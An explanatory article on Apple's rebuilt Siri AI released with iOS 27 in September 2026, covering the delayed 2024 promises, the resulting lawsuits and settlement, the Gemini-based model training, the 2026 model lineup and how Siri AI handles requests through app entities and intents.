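# Siri AI in iOS 27: Apple's rebuilt assistant, its September 2026 release and its absence from EU iPhones and from China

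## Siri before 2026 and the assistant Apple promised in 2024

Siri AI is a rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, computers and watches. Apple released it on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, that year's iPhone software, and matching updates for its other devices (Apple, 2026). It launched in English as a beta, a public version that Apple still considered unfinished. Apple did not release it in China on any device, or in the European Union on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch.

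In June 2024, Apple announced much of what the new assistant does, and it advertised those features with the phones it sold that autumn. The phones went on sale without them, and for two more years their owners mostly had the old Siri.

### How the old Siri worked

Siri arrived with the iPhone 4s in 2011, and Cult of Mac's *Siri* describes it as groundbreaking for its time. Software turned the user's speech into text, then matched the text to one of a fixed set of commands that Apple's engineers had written, such as starting a timer, calling a contact, playing a song or reporting the weather. Each command had blanks to fill, such as the duration in "set a timer for ten minutes". Siri then ran the code for that command and gave a reply from a template.

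This worked very well for timers because it was fast and did the same thing every time. It worked poorly for requests that had no matching command, needed two commands at once, or depended on something the user had said a minute earlier. Siri often responded to these by offering a web search or treating the request as the nearest command it had. Engineers had to add new abilities more or less one at a time.

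Developers train a large language model, by contrast, on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A model that does this well enough can also answer questions, summarise documents and follow instructions in wording that no engineer anticipated, so users aren't limited to a fixed list of commands. But it is less reliable, because it generates a likely answer, which may be false, and can answer the same question differently on different days. Errors that are a nuisance in a chatbot are more serious in an assistant that can send messages, because it may send the wrong text to the wrong person.

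A language model on its own only produces text, so developers connect it to other software through tool calling. They give the model descriptions of the available operations, such as searching the user's mail or creating a calendar entry. The model writes a request for one of them in a set format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which can then answer the user or request another operation. An AI agent repeats this loop until it has finished a task, choosing each step based on the last result. For example, working out when someone should leave for the airport to collect a relative requires a flight number from an email, the live arrival time and a traffic estimate. An agent can look these up in turn, but the old Siri could do so only if Apple had written a command for airport pickups.

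Companies usually train one large general-purpose model, called a foundation model, and adapt it to many such jobs rather than train a separate model for each. Where the model runs matters for an assistant that reads private mail. A model on the phone keeps the data there and works without a connection, but the phone's memory and battery limit how large it can be. A server can run a much more capable model, but the user's data has to be sent to it. Apple chose to use both, with small models on the device and larger ones on Private Cloud Compute, a server system it designed so that nobody, including Apple, can read or keep what users send.

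### The promise of June 2024 and the delay of March 2025

Apple presented this plan on 10 June 2024 at WWDC, its yearly conference for software developers, under the name Apple Intelligence. The name covers a range of AI features, among them tools for rewriting text and summarising notifications. The part that drew most attention was a more personal Siri, with abilities the old one lacked:

- Personal context: Siri would find facts in the user's own messages, email, calendar and photos. A user could ask for the podcast a friend had recommended without remembering whether the recommendation came by text or by email.
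- Onscreen awareness: Siri would be able to act on whatever the screen was showing. If a friend texted a new address, the user could tell Siri to add it to the friend's contact card.
- App actions: Siri would carry out operations inside apps, including other companies' apps, provided that their developers made those operations available through an Apple interface called App Intents.

In the recorded keynote, Kelsey Peterson, an Apple manager, asked Siri when her mother's flight would land and then about their lunch plans, and Siri answered from her email and messages. These requests show why the project was difficult, since each answer depends on a chain of steps and the chance of an error grows with each one. If each of four steps works nine times in ten, all four work only about two times in three.

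Apple said at first that it would release the Apple Intelligence features over the following year, according to MacTrast's *Apple Asks Judge to Siri AI Lawsuit, Says Plaintiffs Took ‘Unsupported Leap’*. It advertised the new Siri before releasing it, in commercials and videos that ran when the iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). PhoneArena's *This is how much eligible U.S. iPhone users might receive* describes one commercial, "More Personal Siri", starring the British actress Bella Ramsey. At a business event, she sees a man whose name she has forgotten and asks Siri who she met at a certain café a couple of months earlier. Siri answers in time for her to greet him by name, although no iPhone on sale at the time could do this.

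Other Apple Intelligence features began to reach American users that October and EU iPhones the following spring, but the new Siri was not among them. On 7 March 2025 Apple announced that work on the new Siri was taking longer than expected and that it now hoped to deliver the features "in the coming year". It withdrew the commercials, which MacRumors notes had been running for several months.

### Why it took so long

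Two weeks after the announcement, Apple had moved Siri from John Giannandrea, its head of AI, to Mike Rockwell, who had led the development of the Vision Pro headset, according to a 21 March 2025 entry in Tsai's running record of the affair, linked from his *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (2026). Cupertino Lens' *WWDC 2026* adds that the chief executive, Tim Cook, had come to doubt that Giannandrea could turn his group's research into products, that Rockwell volunteered for the job, and that Apple had him report to Craig Federighi, the head of software. Cupertino Lens is a little-known site, so these details deserve some caution, though Bloomberg also reported in March 2025 that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea. Apple announced Giannandrea's retirement that December.

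The new management did not give a date. At the June 2025 conference Apple talked mostly about a new visual design, and Dipanjan Chatterjee, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fortune (2025) that the silence around Siri was "deafening". In interviews that week, Federighi said Apple had worked on two designs for the new Siri and had concluded, after months of effort, that the earlier one would never be reliable enough to release.

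Rockwell gave the longest account a year later, in a talk to journalists after the June 2026 conference. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* prints it in full. He said his team had a working version in 2025 that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri" and added tool calling. The team felt it fell short of the experience they wanted, and they already had another design that required much more extensive changes, so they dropped the working version and rebuilt Siri from the ground up on new models. He credited the rebuild with giving Siri its own app, the ability to handle images as well as words, and the same behaviour on every Apple device.

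This is plausible as engineering. A system that adds a language model to the old commands still has to sort requests between the two, and a conversation that moves between them can lose context. Rockwell did not spell this out, but it is the obvious weakness of an incremental design. TechRadar also attended the talk, and its *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) accepts that the rebuild was probably the right decision but questions why it came so late. The article suggests that a company with Apple's experience, and so many rival models to study, might have known from the start what a real AI assistant would need.

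The account begins in 2025, so it doesn't fully answer Apple's critics. Their complaint was about June and September 2024, when the company first showed the features and then used them to sell phones. A version that worked at some point in 2025 is weak evidence of what existed before then. Bloomberg reported that Apple had only a "barely working prototype" when it began promoting Apple Intelligence in the autumn of 2024, according to Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*. Bloomberg also obtained an account of a Siri staff meeting in March 2025, at which a senior manager said the features worked properly between two-thirds and 80 percent of the time. Stuff's *Apple explains why the big Siri AI revamp took so long* recalls accusations that some of what Apple had demonstrated was only a concept.

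These accounts don't necessarily conflict. A weak prototype in late 2024 could have improved enough by the spring to work most of the time, and a team could fairly call that "working" and still refuse to ship it. Rockwell's explanation does not refute the charge that Apple advertised the features before it knew whether it could build them.

The rebuild was also delayed. In February 2026, news outlets reported that Apple was moving some features from a planned March update to later ones in May and September, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Claims It Misled Investors*. When Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026, its description led with personal context, knowledge of the wider world and onscreen awareness, two of which it had promised in 2024. Fortune (2026) likewise treated the announcement as fulfilling the earlier promise. Apple had used Google's Gemini models in training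 the ones behind Siri AI, as Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports.

### The advertising complaint and the lawsuits

The quickest of the American disputes went to the National Advertising Division, an industry self-regulatory body, rather than to a court. The division reviewed Apple's claim that Apple Intelligence was "available now". In April 2025 it recommended that Apple change or drop the claim, because the web page put those words above features that had not been ready when the iPhone 16 went on sale. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but said it would follow the recommendations. By then it had already withdrawn the Ramsey commercial.

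Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in the federal court for Northern California on 19 March 2025. Clarkson Law Firm's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) confirms the date, though several news outlets give the year as 2024. Seven related suits followed, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. The plaintiffs accused Apple of false advertising and unfair competition. They alleged that Apple had led people to believe they were buying a device with features that did not exist, in a passage quoted in LegalReader's *Apple Agrees to Pay $250m to Settle Consumer Claims Over “Apple Intelligence”* (2026).

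The plaintiffs argued that the advertising led buyers to pay more for their phones than they otherwise would have, according to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026). On this theory, delivering the features in a free update two years later would not undo the harm, because buyers had already overpaid when they bought the phones. Still, the delivery could have made a jury less sympathetic, and the plaintiffs' lawyers, in a filing that Law360 quotes, listed the timing of the features' eventual release among the risks of continuing the case.

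The two sides reached a deal in December 2025 and made the terms public in May 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Apple pays $250 million and admits no wrongdoing. Apple said publicly that it settled to stay focused on its products, as quoted in Cult of Mac's *Apple settlement will pay out $250 million over delayed Siri AI*.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally approved the deal on 17 July 2026. According to its *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the deal covers US residents who bought any iPhone 16 model, an iPhone 15 Pro or an iPhone 15 Pro Max in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, other than for resale. Five of the plaintiffs objected, arguing that some buyers had much stronger claims than others and that the court should consider dividing the class into groups. The judge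 disagreed, reasoning that the missing Siri features had the same value on every eligible phone.

The standard payment is $25 per phone, and it can rise to $95 if few people claim. The Next Web puts the number of eligible owners at roughly 36 million. If all of them claimed for one phone each, the standard payments would total $900 million, more than three times the $250 million fund, so the deal depended on most owners not claiming. Most have not so far. MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) reports that the lawyers told the court in November 2026 to expect at least $61 per phone. At that rate the entire fund would cover about 4.1 million phones, or one in nine, and the real number will be lower because the lawyers' fees come out of the same fund. Tsai, a software developer who blogs about Apple, found $25 poor consolation for someone who had bought an $800 phone for features that never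 shipped. He was not sure what would be better, since a refund a year later is of little use to someone who no longer has their old phone.

Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to claim, according to *Here's how iPhone users can get up to $95* (Scribner, 2026). The judge will consider final approval on 24 February 2027, and MacRumors (2026) expects payments to begin several months later.

A separate case brought by Apple shareholders is still open. South Korea's National Pension Service leads it on behalf of people who bought Apple stock between 3 May 2024 and 1 May 2025. The January 2026 complaint, as summarised by the investor law firm Kessler Topaz, names Cook, Federighi and Peterson among the defendants. The investors allege that Apple misstated how long the advanced Siri features would take, that the features were very unlikely to be ready for the iPhone 16, and that their absence would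 hurt sales. The suit also concerns whether Apple misled investors about its compliance with a court order on the App Store, issued in its dispute with the games company Epic.

Apple asked the court in February 2026 to dismiss the case. Its lawyers called it a "massive and unsupported leap" to blame fraud for what they described as temporary drops in the share price, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026). The court has not ruled on that argument because the Supreme Court agreed to hear the Epic dispute, which overlaps with the App Store half of the investors' complaint. On 17 July 2026, the same day the consumer settlement received provisional approval, the judge paused the whole suit until the Supreme Court decides. The next date is a status conference on 2 February 2027, according to Kessler Topaz's notice on the case.

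## The agreement with Google and the models behind Siri AI

Apple needed stronger models for the rebuilt Siri than the ones it had. On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google issued a joint statement announcing a "multi-year collaboration" in which the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the general-purpose models that run Apple Intelligence, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). The new models would help run future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personal Siri due that year. The companies said Apple had chosen Google's technology after "careful evaluation" because it was the most capable foundation, and that Apple Intelligence would still run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute.

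The companies did not say how many years the agreement would last, what the price was or which Gemini model was involved. They also did not explain what "based on" meant. The phrase could describe a model that Google built and Apple adjusted, or one that Apple trained with Gemini's help. It was also unclear why Apple needed Google's cloud technology if everything would run on Apple's own system.

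When investors asked about this on Apple's earnings call at the end of January, Tim Cook repeated that Google's technology was the best foundation for Apple's models, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* (2026), and said that Apple was not releasing details of the arrangement. A few days later Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told its investors that Google was Apple's "preferred cloud provider", 9to5Mac reported. Apple disclosed some details in June, saying that it had trained the new models on Google's TPU chips and would run the most capable one in Google's data centres.

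### Reports about the price and the other candidates

Public information about the price comes from unnamed sources. Two months before the announcement, Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported that Apple planned to pay about that amount for a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute its answers. Apple's own cloud model at the time had 150 billion, an eighth as many, according to PhoneArena's *Apple will reportedly pay Google $1 billion*. The Financial Times later reported that the deal was a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a summary of the coverage by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

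A billion dollars a year is small next to the roughly $20 billion that Google pays Apple each year to be the default search engine on iPhones, according to the DeepLearning.AI summary. Fortune (2026) suggested that Google's bigger gain might be access to roughly 1.5 billion iPhone users, and perhaps a share of the revenue from what they buy through the new Siri.

The 1.2 trillion figure may not apply to any model in Siri AI today. According to the same summary, it described a model that Apple reportedly called version 10 and planned to use in a Siri update in spring 2026. A more capable version 11 would follow with iOS 27 and might run on Google's servers. Apple did not release the new Siri that spring, and it has never published the size of its 2026 server models.

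Apple reportedly also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's would have cost $1.5 billion a year, according to a CNET article reprinted in APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*. If so, Google may have won partly on price, although the joint statement mentions only capability. Fortune reported another theory, that Google could offer stronger data privacy guarantees than the other two because it owns its cloud. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had made a "conscious decision" not to supply Apple because it was developing its own device. OpenAI would have reason to say this even if it had lost the contract.

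Reports also differ on how long Apple means to depend on Google. PhoneArena described Gemini as a stopgap until Apple's own models were good enough. Cook told analysts that Apple would keep pursuing its "own things" independently, according to heise online's *Apple figures*. The DeepLearning.AI summary instead described Apple as withdrawing from an immensely costly race. In March 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Apple's model team had not given up on in-house models. But it was unclear what the team was now trying to do, according to 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes*.

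### What "built with Gemini" means

News coverage describes Google's part in Siri AI in at least three ways: Gemini runs Siri, Apple trained its models with Gemini, or the two companies developed the models together. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, uses the most common wording, "powered by", and the European Commission has also called Siri AI powered by Google. Lovejoy blames some of the confusion on Google's use of the name Gemini for both its models and its Android assistant, which competes with Siri.

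Apple addressed the question on 8 June 2026, in a talk to journalists after it announced Siri AI. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* quotes the talk at length. "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," said Federighi, Apple's head of software. He said Apple used neither the Gemini app nor the models that Google provides to its customers, and that it did not rely on Google Search for facts about the world. His statements rule out sending users' requests to the publicly available Gemini, but they would still be true if Apple ran a private model that Google had built for it, which is roughly what Bloomberg had described.

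The 2026 family has five models. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said Apple had trained four of them on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", meaning Google's most capable ones, as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). He did not include the fifth and strongest, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, in that remark, and said only that its quality was similar to that of Gemini's frontier models.

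Engineers call this kind of training distillation. A large "teacher" model answers many questions, and a smaller "student" model learns to produce the same answers. The student usually ends up weaker than its teacher but better than if it had trained on ordinary text alone, and it takes far less computing power to run. MacRumors called Google's contribution "distillation-based", which fairly describes what Subramanya said. The phrase is MacRumors' own, though *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, also from DeepLearning.AI, attributes it to him.

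The Information had reported the method three months earlier. Its report, quoted by Gruber (2026), said that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and could use it to produce smaller models. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) reports that Apple could ask Gemini to carry out tasks and write out its reasoning, then train a small model on both the reasoning and the answers. 9to5Mac's account of The Information's report adds that a small model trained with this much access can also learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations, which can work better than copying its answers.

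Suppose the teacher is continuing the sentence "Her flight lands in" and gives Paris a probability of 60 percent, Lyon 30 percent and everything else 10 percent. A student trained only on the finished answer learns "Paris". If Apple has access to the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to match them, so the student also learns that Lyon was a reasonable guess and that most other words were not. Each example then carries much more information. Subramanya mentioned only outputs, and Apple has not said whether it used anything from inside Gemini.

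The one piece of physical evidence comes from Simon (2026). For *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, he studied the larger of Apple's two on-device models on his own Mac. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so he worked from the outside, measuring what the model read from storage, how much memory it held and how it counted text. He found that its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces for the model to process, has the same vocabulary of 262,144 pieces as Gemma 3, one of Google's downloadable models. A shared vocabulary makes it easy to match a teacher's percentages piece by piece, but the two models would also share one if Apple had started from a model that Google had already trained, or had only borrowed the tokenizer. The match therefore confirms a connection with Google but doesn't show how extensive it is.

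Apple's written descriptions don't settle this either. Apple (2026) called the models "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* refers to using "the technologies behind" Gemini. NVIDIA, which supplies some of the hardware, described the models as custom-built by Apple and Google. On its machine-learning research page, Apple says that all five models shared "a common initial foundation" before it specialised them, but does not say who trained that foundation or whether any of it came from Gemini.

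The best-supported claim is therefore that Apple used Gemini to train its models, at least for four of the five. "Developed jointly" is also accurate, since both Apple and NVIDIA describe the models that way, but nobody has published how the companies divided the work. "Gemini runs Siri" is misleading for those four models. It could be close to the truth for Cloud Pro, because everything Apple has said in public is consistent with that model being a specially modified Gemini under an Apple name. Apple has not disclosed how it made Cloud Pro or which Gemini models served as teachers. Whether Siri runs on Gemini or was only trained with it has practical consequences in China, where Google does not offer Gemini.

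### The 2025 models and 2-bit compression

Apple had been building its own models before the agreement. The *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025) describes the two main ones, a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on the device and a larger one that runs on Private Cloud Compute. Both were designed to support 15 languages and to understand images as well as text (Apple, 2025).

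Memory was the main obstacle on the phone. Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, or two bytes, so three billion parameters would need 6 gigabytes (GB). The iPhone 15 Pro, the oldest phone that runs Apple Intelligence, has 8 GB in total. Apple cut each parameter to 2 bits, a quarter of a byte, which reduces the requirement to 0.75 GB. Running the model takes somewhat more, because the phone also has to store intermediate results while generating text.

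Two bits can represent only four values, so Apple has to round every parameter to one of four levels. If the levels are -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, for example, a parameter of 0.9 becomes 0.5. Rounding a finished model this crudely degrades it badly, because small errors accumulate across billions of parameters. Apple instead used quantization-aware training, in which the model computes with rounded parameters while it is still learning. Training can then compensate for the rounding error in one parameter by adjusting others.

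Apple saved more memory by having parts of the model share the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. The cache grows with every word, so sharing it saves the most memory in long conversations.

The 2025 server model used a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. This gives it a large model's range of knowledge with much less computation. Apple combined this design with what it called parallel tracks, smaller networks that work side by side and exchange results only occasionally, so the chips spend less time waiting for each other.

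Google's model was too large to fit on a phone through compression alone. Even at 2 bits per parameter, the 1.2-trillion-parameter model in Bloomberg's report would take up 300 GB, more than the entire storage of a 256 GB iPhone. Apple could use distillation to transfer some of a large model's ability to one small enough to fit.

### The five models of 2026

Apple calls the 2026 models its third generation. It has published sizes only for the two that run on the device.

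| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion | General text and image tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer devices with more memory | 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion work at a time | Expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Not published | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's servers | Not published | Creating and editing images |
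| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | Not published | Complex reasoning, tasks that use several tools |

AFM stands for Apple Foundation Model. According to 9to5Mac, the D in the image model's name stands for diffusion, a method that starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture appears.

Core is a new version of the 3-billion-parameter model from 2025, and Cloud is an improved version of that year's server model. Core Advanced and Cloud Pro are additions to the lineup. The number of languages Apple evaluated rose to 25, although Siri AI launched only in English.

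Apple trained the models on publicly available and licensed material, open-source data, data from its own studies and synthetic data (data generated by other models). Gemini's outputs would count as synthetic data, but Apple's research page doesn't mention them. Apple says it used none of its users' private data or interactions. After the initial training, Apple fine-tuned the models on example answers and put them through several rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Apple then compressed the models with quantization-aware training, as it had in 2025, but the research page doesn't specify the number of bits.

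Cloud Pro is the first model for which Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centres. It runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics processors alongside Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud (2026) says the companies jointly built the serving platform, which handles live requests. Apple keeps control of the software and says its usual privacy guarantees apply. Under the January statement, Apple Intelligence would keep running on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute. That is still literally true, but many readers would have taken it to mean Apple's own machines, and the hardest requests now run on Google's.

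Server capacity is also limited. Apple sets daily limits on image generation and some other features because they depend on large server models, and it raises the limits for most customers who pay for iCloud+ storage.

### How a 20-billion-parameter model fits on a phone

Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as Core. At 2 bits each, they take up 5 GB, close to the 4.95 GB that Simon measured for the model's file on his Mac. A phone with 12 GB of memory could hold that, but it would have much less room left for apps.

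Apple therefore leaves the full model in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos and apps, and loads only the parts it needs into working memory. This doesn't work with an ordinary mixture of experts, which may choose different experts for every token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes in one step. If every token required loading a billion new parameters, or 250 megabytes, from storage that reads 3 GB a second, the loading alone would take about a twelfth of a second each time.

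Core Advanced changes experts far less often. A small component reads the whole request first and picks a suitable set of experts. Those join a larger group of shared experts that always stay in memory, and together they work like an ordinary small model. As the answer gets longer, the component periodically checks whether a different set would be better. On Simon's Mac, it selected a set about every 32 tokens, which would cut the loading time in the example to under 3 thousandths of a second per token. Apple based the design on Instruction-Following Pruning, a technique from its own researchers.

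Apple also decides in advance how many parameters each feature uses. In Apple's published tests, the new voices and dictation used 1 billion, the smallest setting. Harder tasks can use up to 4 billion.

Simon's measurements suggest that the design does what Apple intended. Shortly after a long request, Core Advanced and its separate safety models together held 2.0 GiB of memory (a GiB is slightly more than a GB), against about 15 GiB for an open model of the same class. On 20 maths problems, Core Advanced used about a third of the energy of the most efficient open model he ran, but it solved the fewest of the four models. The test was small and run on one laptop, and a phone might behave differently, but Apple's own developer guide also advises against using the on-device model for basic maths, code and logical reasoning.

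Many people with a recent iPhone don't have Core Advanced. In June 2026 Apple listed the devices that support it as the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max, the Vision Pro with an M5 chip, and newer iPads and Macs with at least 12 GB of memory. The standard iPhone 17 has 8 GB and does not qualify (The Decoder, *Apple Intelligence gets a second shot with help from Google and Nvidia*, 2026). Other supported phones can still run Siri AI, but without the expressive voices and improved dictation.

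### Apple's evaluation results

Apple tested the new models mainly by having its own human graders compare the models' answers with those of earlier Apple systems. The graders considered how well each answer followed instructions, whether it was true and how well it was presented. For prompts with pictures, they also judged how well the model interpreted the image. The last column below shows what is left after subtracting the two published percentages from 100, presumably the cases in which graders had no preference.

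| Comparison | Preferred the new system | Preferred the old one | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
| Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% |

The server model improved much more than the small one. When graders had a preference on text, they chose the new Cloud model about 88 percent of the time and the new Core model about 66 percent. The small model may have improved less because it was already close to what 3 billion parameters can do, but Apple changed so much at once that the cause is hard to isolate. The results also can't show how much of the improvement came from Gemini.

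Graders rated the new voices out of five. Core Advanced scored 4.15, against 3.87 for Apple's existing voice system. On casual, conversational text, the scores were 4.24 and 3.82. Apple considers a difference of even 0.1 highly noticeable.

Apple reported Cloud Pro's results only as relative gains over Cloud: about 10 percent in overall satisfaction with text answers, 14 percent with image understanding and 14 percent in maths. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting scores, because a 10 percent relative gain could mean a rise from 50 to 55 or from 80 to 88. If the figures are representative, Cloud Pro is only modestly better on everyday questions, and the case for running it on Google's hardware depends on the harder tasks Apple built it for.

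Apple's tests cover general answers, voices and dictation. It published no results for finding a fact in someone's email or completing a series of actions in several apps, the abilities it had failed to deliver in 2024. It also compared the models only with its own older systems, whereas in 2025 it had included open models from other developers. Subramanya said Cloud Pro is about as good as Google's best models but gave no figures. All the results date from June, three months before release, and Apple said it would keep improving the models during the beta period. It promised to publish a technical report with updated evaluations and benchmarks later that summer, but the report does not seem to have appeared by early December.

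## What Siri AI does and how it carries out a request

Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026, the first day of that year's WWDC, in a press release titled "Apple introduces Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant". In a demonstration at the conference, an employee asked about a dessert his daughter had mentioned. Siri AI found her text message about coconut cookies, put the cookies on a party menu and shared the menu with a group chat. The Star's *Key app developers have yet to embrace Apple's new Siri AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, points out that Siri AI couldn't do this with WhatsApp messages, because it had no access to them.

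Siri AI can use only the data and actions that apps make available to it, so its usefulness depends on third-party developers as well as on Apple's models.

### The features and their limits

Apple's examples of using personal context include finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message and looking up a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Siri AI can also search content in other companies' apps, but only if the developers add it to Spotlight, the search system built into Apple's devices.

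Onscreen awareness lets a user who gets a text about a potluck dinner discuss with Siri AI what to bring and then save a recipe in the Notes app. Siri AI can also act in apps, for example by drafting an email or editing and sharing a set of photos. It answers questions about the wider world, such as where to see the next solar eclipse, by searching the web for current information.

The iPhone's Camera app has a new Siri mode. The user taps the shutter button and asks about what is in view, or picks a ready-made action such as estimating a meal's nutritional content. Siri mode can also split a restaurant bill between friends, but only in the United States, because it uses Apple Cash, Apple's payment service.

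Visual Intelligence answers similar questions about images on the screen, and Siri AI brought it to the iPad and Mac. iPad users start it from a screenshot, and Mac users press a keyboard shortcut and select part of the display. On the Vision Pro, it also works on physical objects the wearer is looking at. TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026), based on a briefing and demonstrations by Apple, gives the example of a picture of a month's soccer games, which Siri AI appeared to recognise as a schedule it could add to the calendar.

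Write with Siri drafts text almost anywhere the user can type and revises it when the user describes a change. In Mail and Messages, it imitates how the user usually writes to that recipient, such as in short bullet points to a manager. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them through iCloud, so the user can start a conversation on a Mac and continue it on a phone.

Engineers confirmed in a developer Q&A (Apple, 2026) that Siri AI does not run on the HomePod, Apple's smart speaker. It does work in cars through CarPlay. When a developer asked whether it could act on what the car's display was showing, the engineers invited him to file a feature request.

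Apple's September release text lists all the main features from June described above and adds one to the Camera app, which can create a custom pass for the Wallet app. The largest change was to the Apple Watch's availability in the EU. In June, Apple said that watch owners there would get Siri AI, but by the time it was rolling out, Apple had added the watch to the list of devices excluded in the EU. The watch needs an iPhone with Apple Intelligence nearby, which may explain the change.

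### What apps prepare in advance

Suppose a user says, "Text Sam what time Mum's flight lands," and the arrival time is in an email the user's mother forwarded last week. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a developer talk from the June conference, mentions a similar request, texting one's wife her plane ticket. Apple has described most of the components such a request would use, but not always how they work together.

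Before the user speaks, an app describes its content to the system as "app entities", such as the messages in a mail app or the events in a calendar app. The description covers what each item is, how to identify it and which of its properties matter, such as the text of a message. The developer also matches each entity to a schema, a standard definition written by Apple, so Siri AI can handle a message the same way whichever app it comes from.

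The app can then add its entities to the semantic index, the part of Spotlight that searches by meaning. Apple doesn't explain in its talks how this works. Such systems usually turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They do the same with the question and look for the passages whose numbers are closest. If the forwarded email says "Arrival London Heathrow 18:40" instead of "lands", a word search could miss it, but a search by meaning should find it.

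The index also has to be up to date, and Apple tells developers to add new items promptly, update changed ones and remove deleted ones. If the airline moved the flight and the mail app had not yet indexed the email with the new time, Siri AI could find the original email and text Sam the wrong time. Even with both emails in the index, Siri AI has to pick the newer one, and Apple has not documented how it chooses between conflicting results.

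If a collection is too large to index, changes too often or is stored on a remote server, the app can search it itself when Siri AI needs something from it. Apple's sample music app, for example, indexes the user's playlists but looks up songs only on request. The simplest version of this method passes the user's words to the app but doesn't support searching by meaning.

Siri AI also needs a list of things it can do, which developers provide through App Intents. An intent is an action, such as sending a message, together with the details it needs and the code that carries it out. When a developer builds an app, the compiler generates the information Siri needs to find those actions, according to Apple's *App Intents*.

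Actions have schemas too. The schema for sending a message defines which details Siri AI should expect, such as a recipient and some content, and how it should ask for any that are missing. The developer connects those details to the code the app already uses to send messages. Apple supplies the sample phrases and trains the model on them, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate how people will word a request.

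Apple's *Messages* requires a messaging app that lets Siri AI send messages to also let it draft, edit and unsend them, and mark them as read or unread. Xcode, Apple's programming tool, won't build the app until it supports all of these actions. Apple's reason is that a single request can require several of them. For example, Siri AI may need to show a draft before sending a message.

### From the spoken request to the message

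When the user speaks, speech recognition turns the words into text. Software that Apple calls the system orchestrator then builds a prompt (the text a model receives) and chooses which model to send it to. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes the orchestrator as a layer that coordinates the index, the information on the screen and the tools that act inside apps. Apple has not published an example of a prompt. A prompt probably contains the request, the recent conversation and descriptions of the available actions, because a model would need these to choose what to do.

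The orchestrator can use a model on the device or one on Private Cloud Compute. Apple's privacy page says that a request may go to a server when it needs more computing power than the device can provide. Generating an image always needs a server, but Apple has documented no general rule for other requests, so it's unclear where this request would run. An on-device model could probably extract a time from one email, but the request needs both a search and a message, and Apple built its largest model, Cloud Pro, partly for tasks that use several tools.

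The choice affects what leaves the phone. Apple says that the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox, its name for the collection of available actions, work entirely on the device, so the search for the email should happen there. But if a server model has to read the email, the phone must send it at least the relevant part. A developer asked on Apple's forum, in *Spotlight semantic index & entity schemas*, whether Apple also sends content to its servers to index it. The June press release implies that it does not.

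Once the model has the email, it can find the scheduled time, 18:40. If the plane is two hours late, Sam gets the wrong time even though Siri AI has read the email correctly. Siri AI can search the web for current information, but Apple has not documented when it would check a flight's status without being asked.

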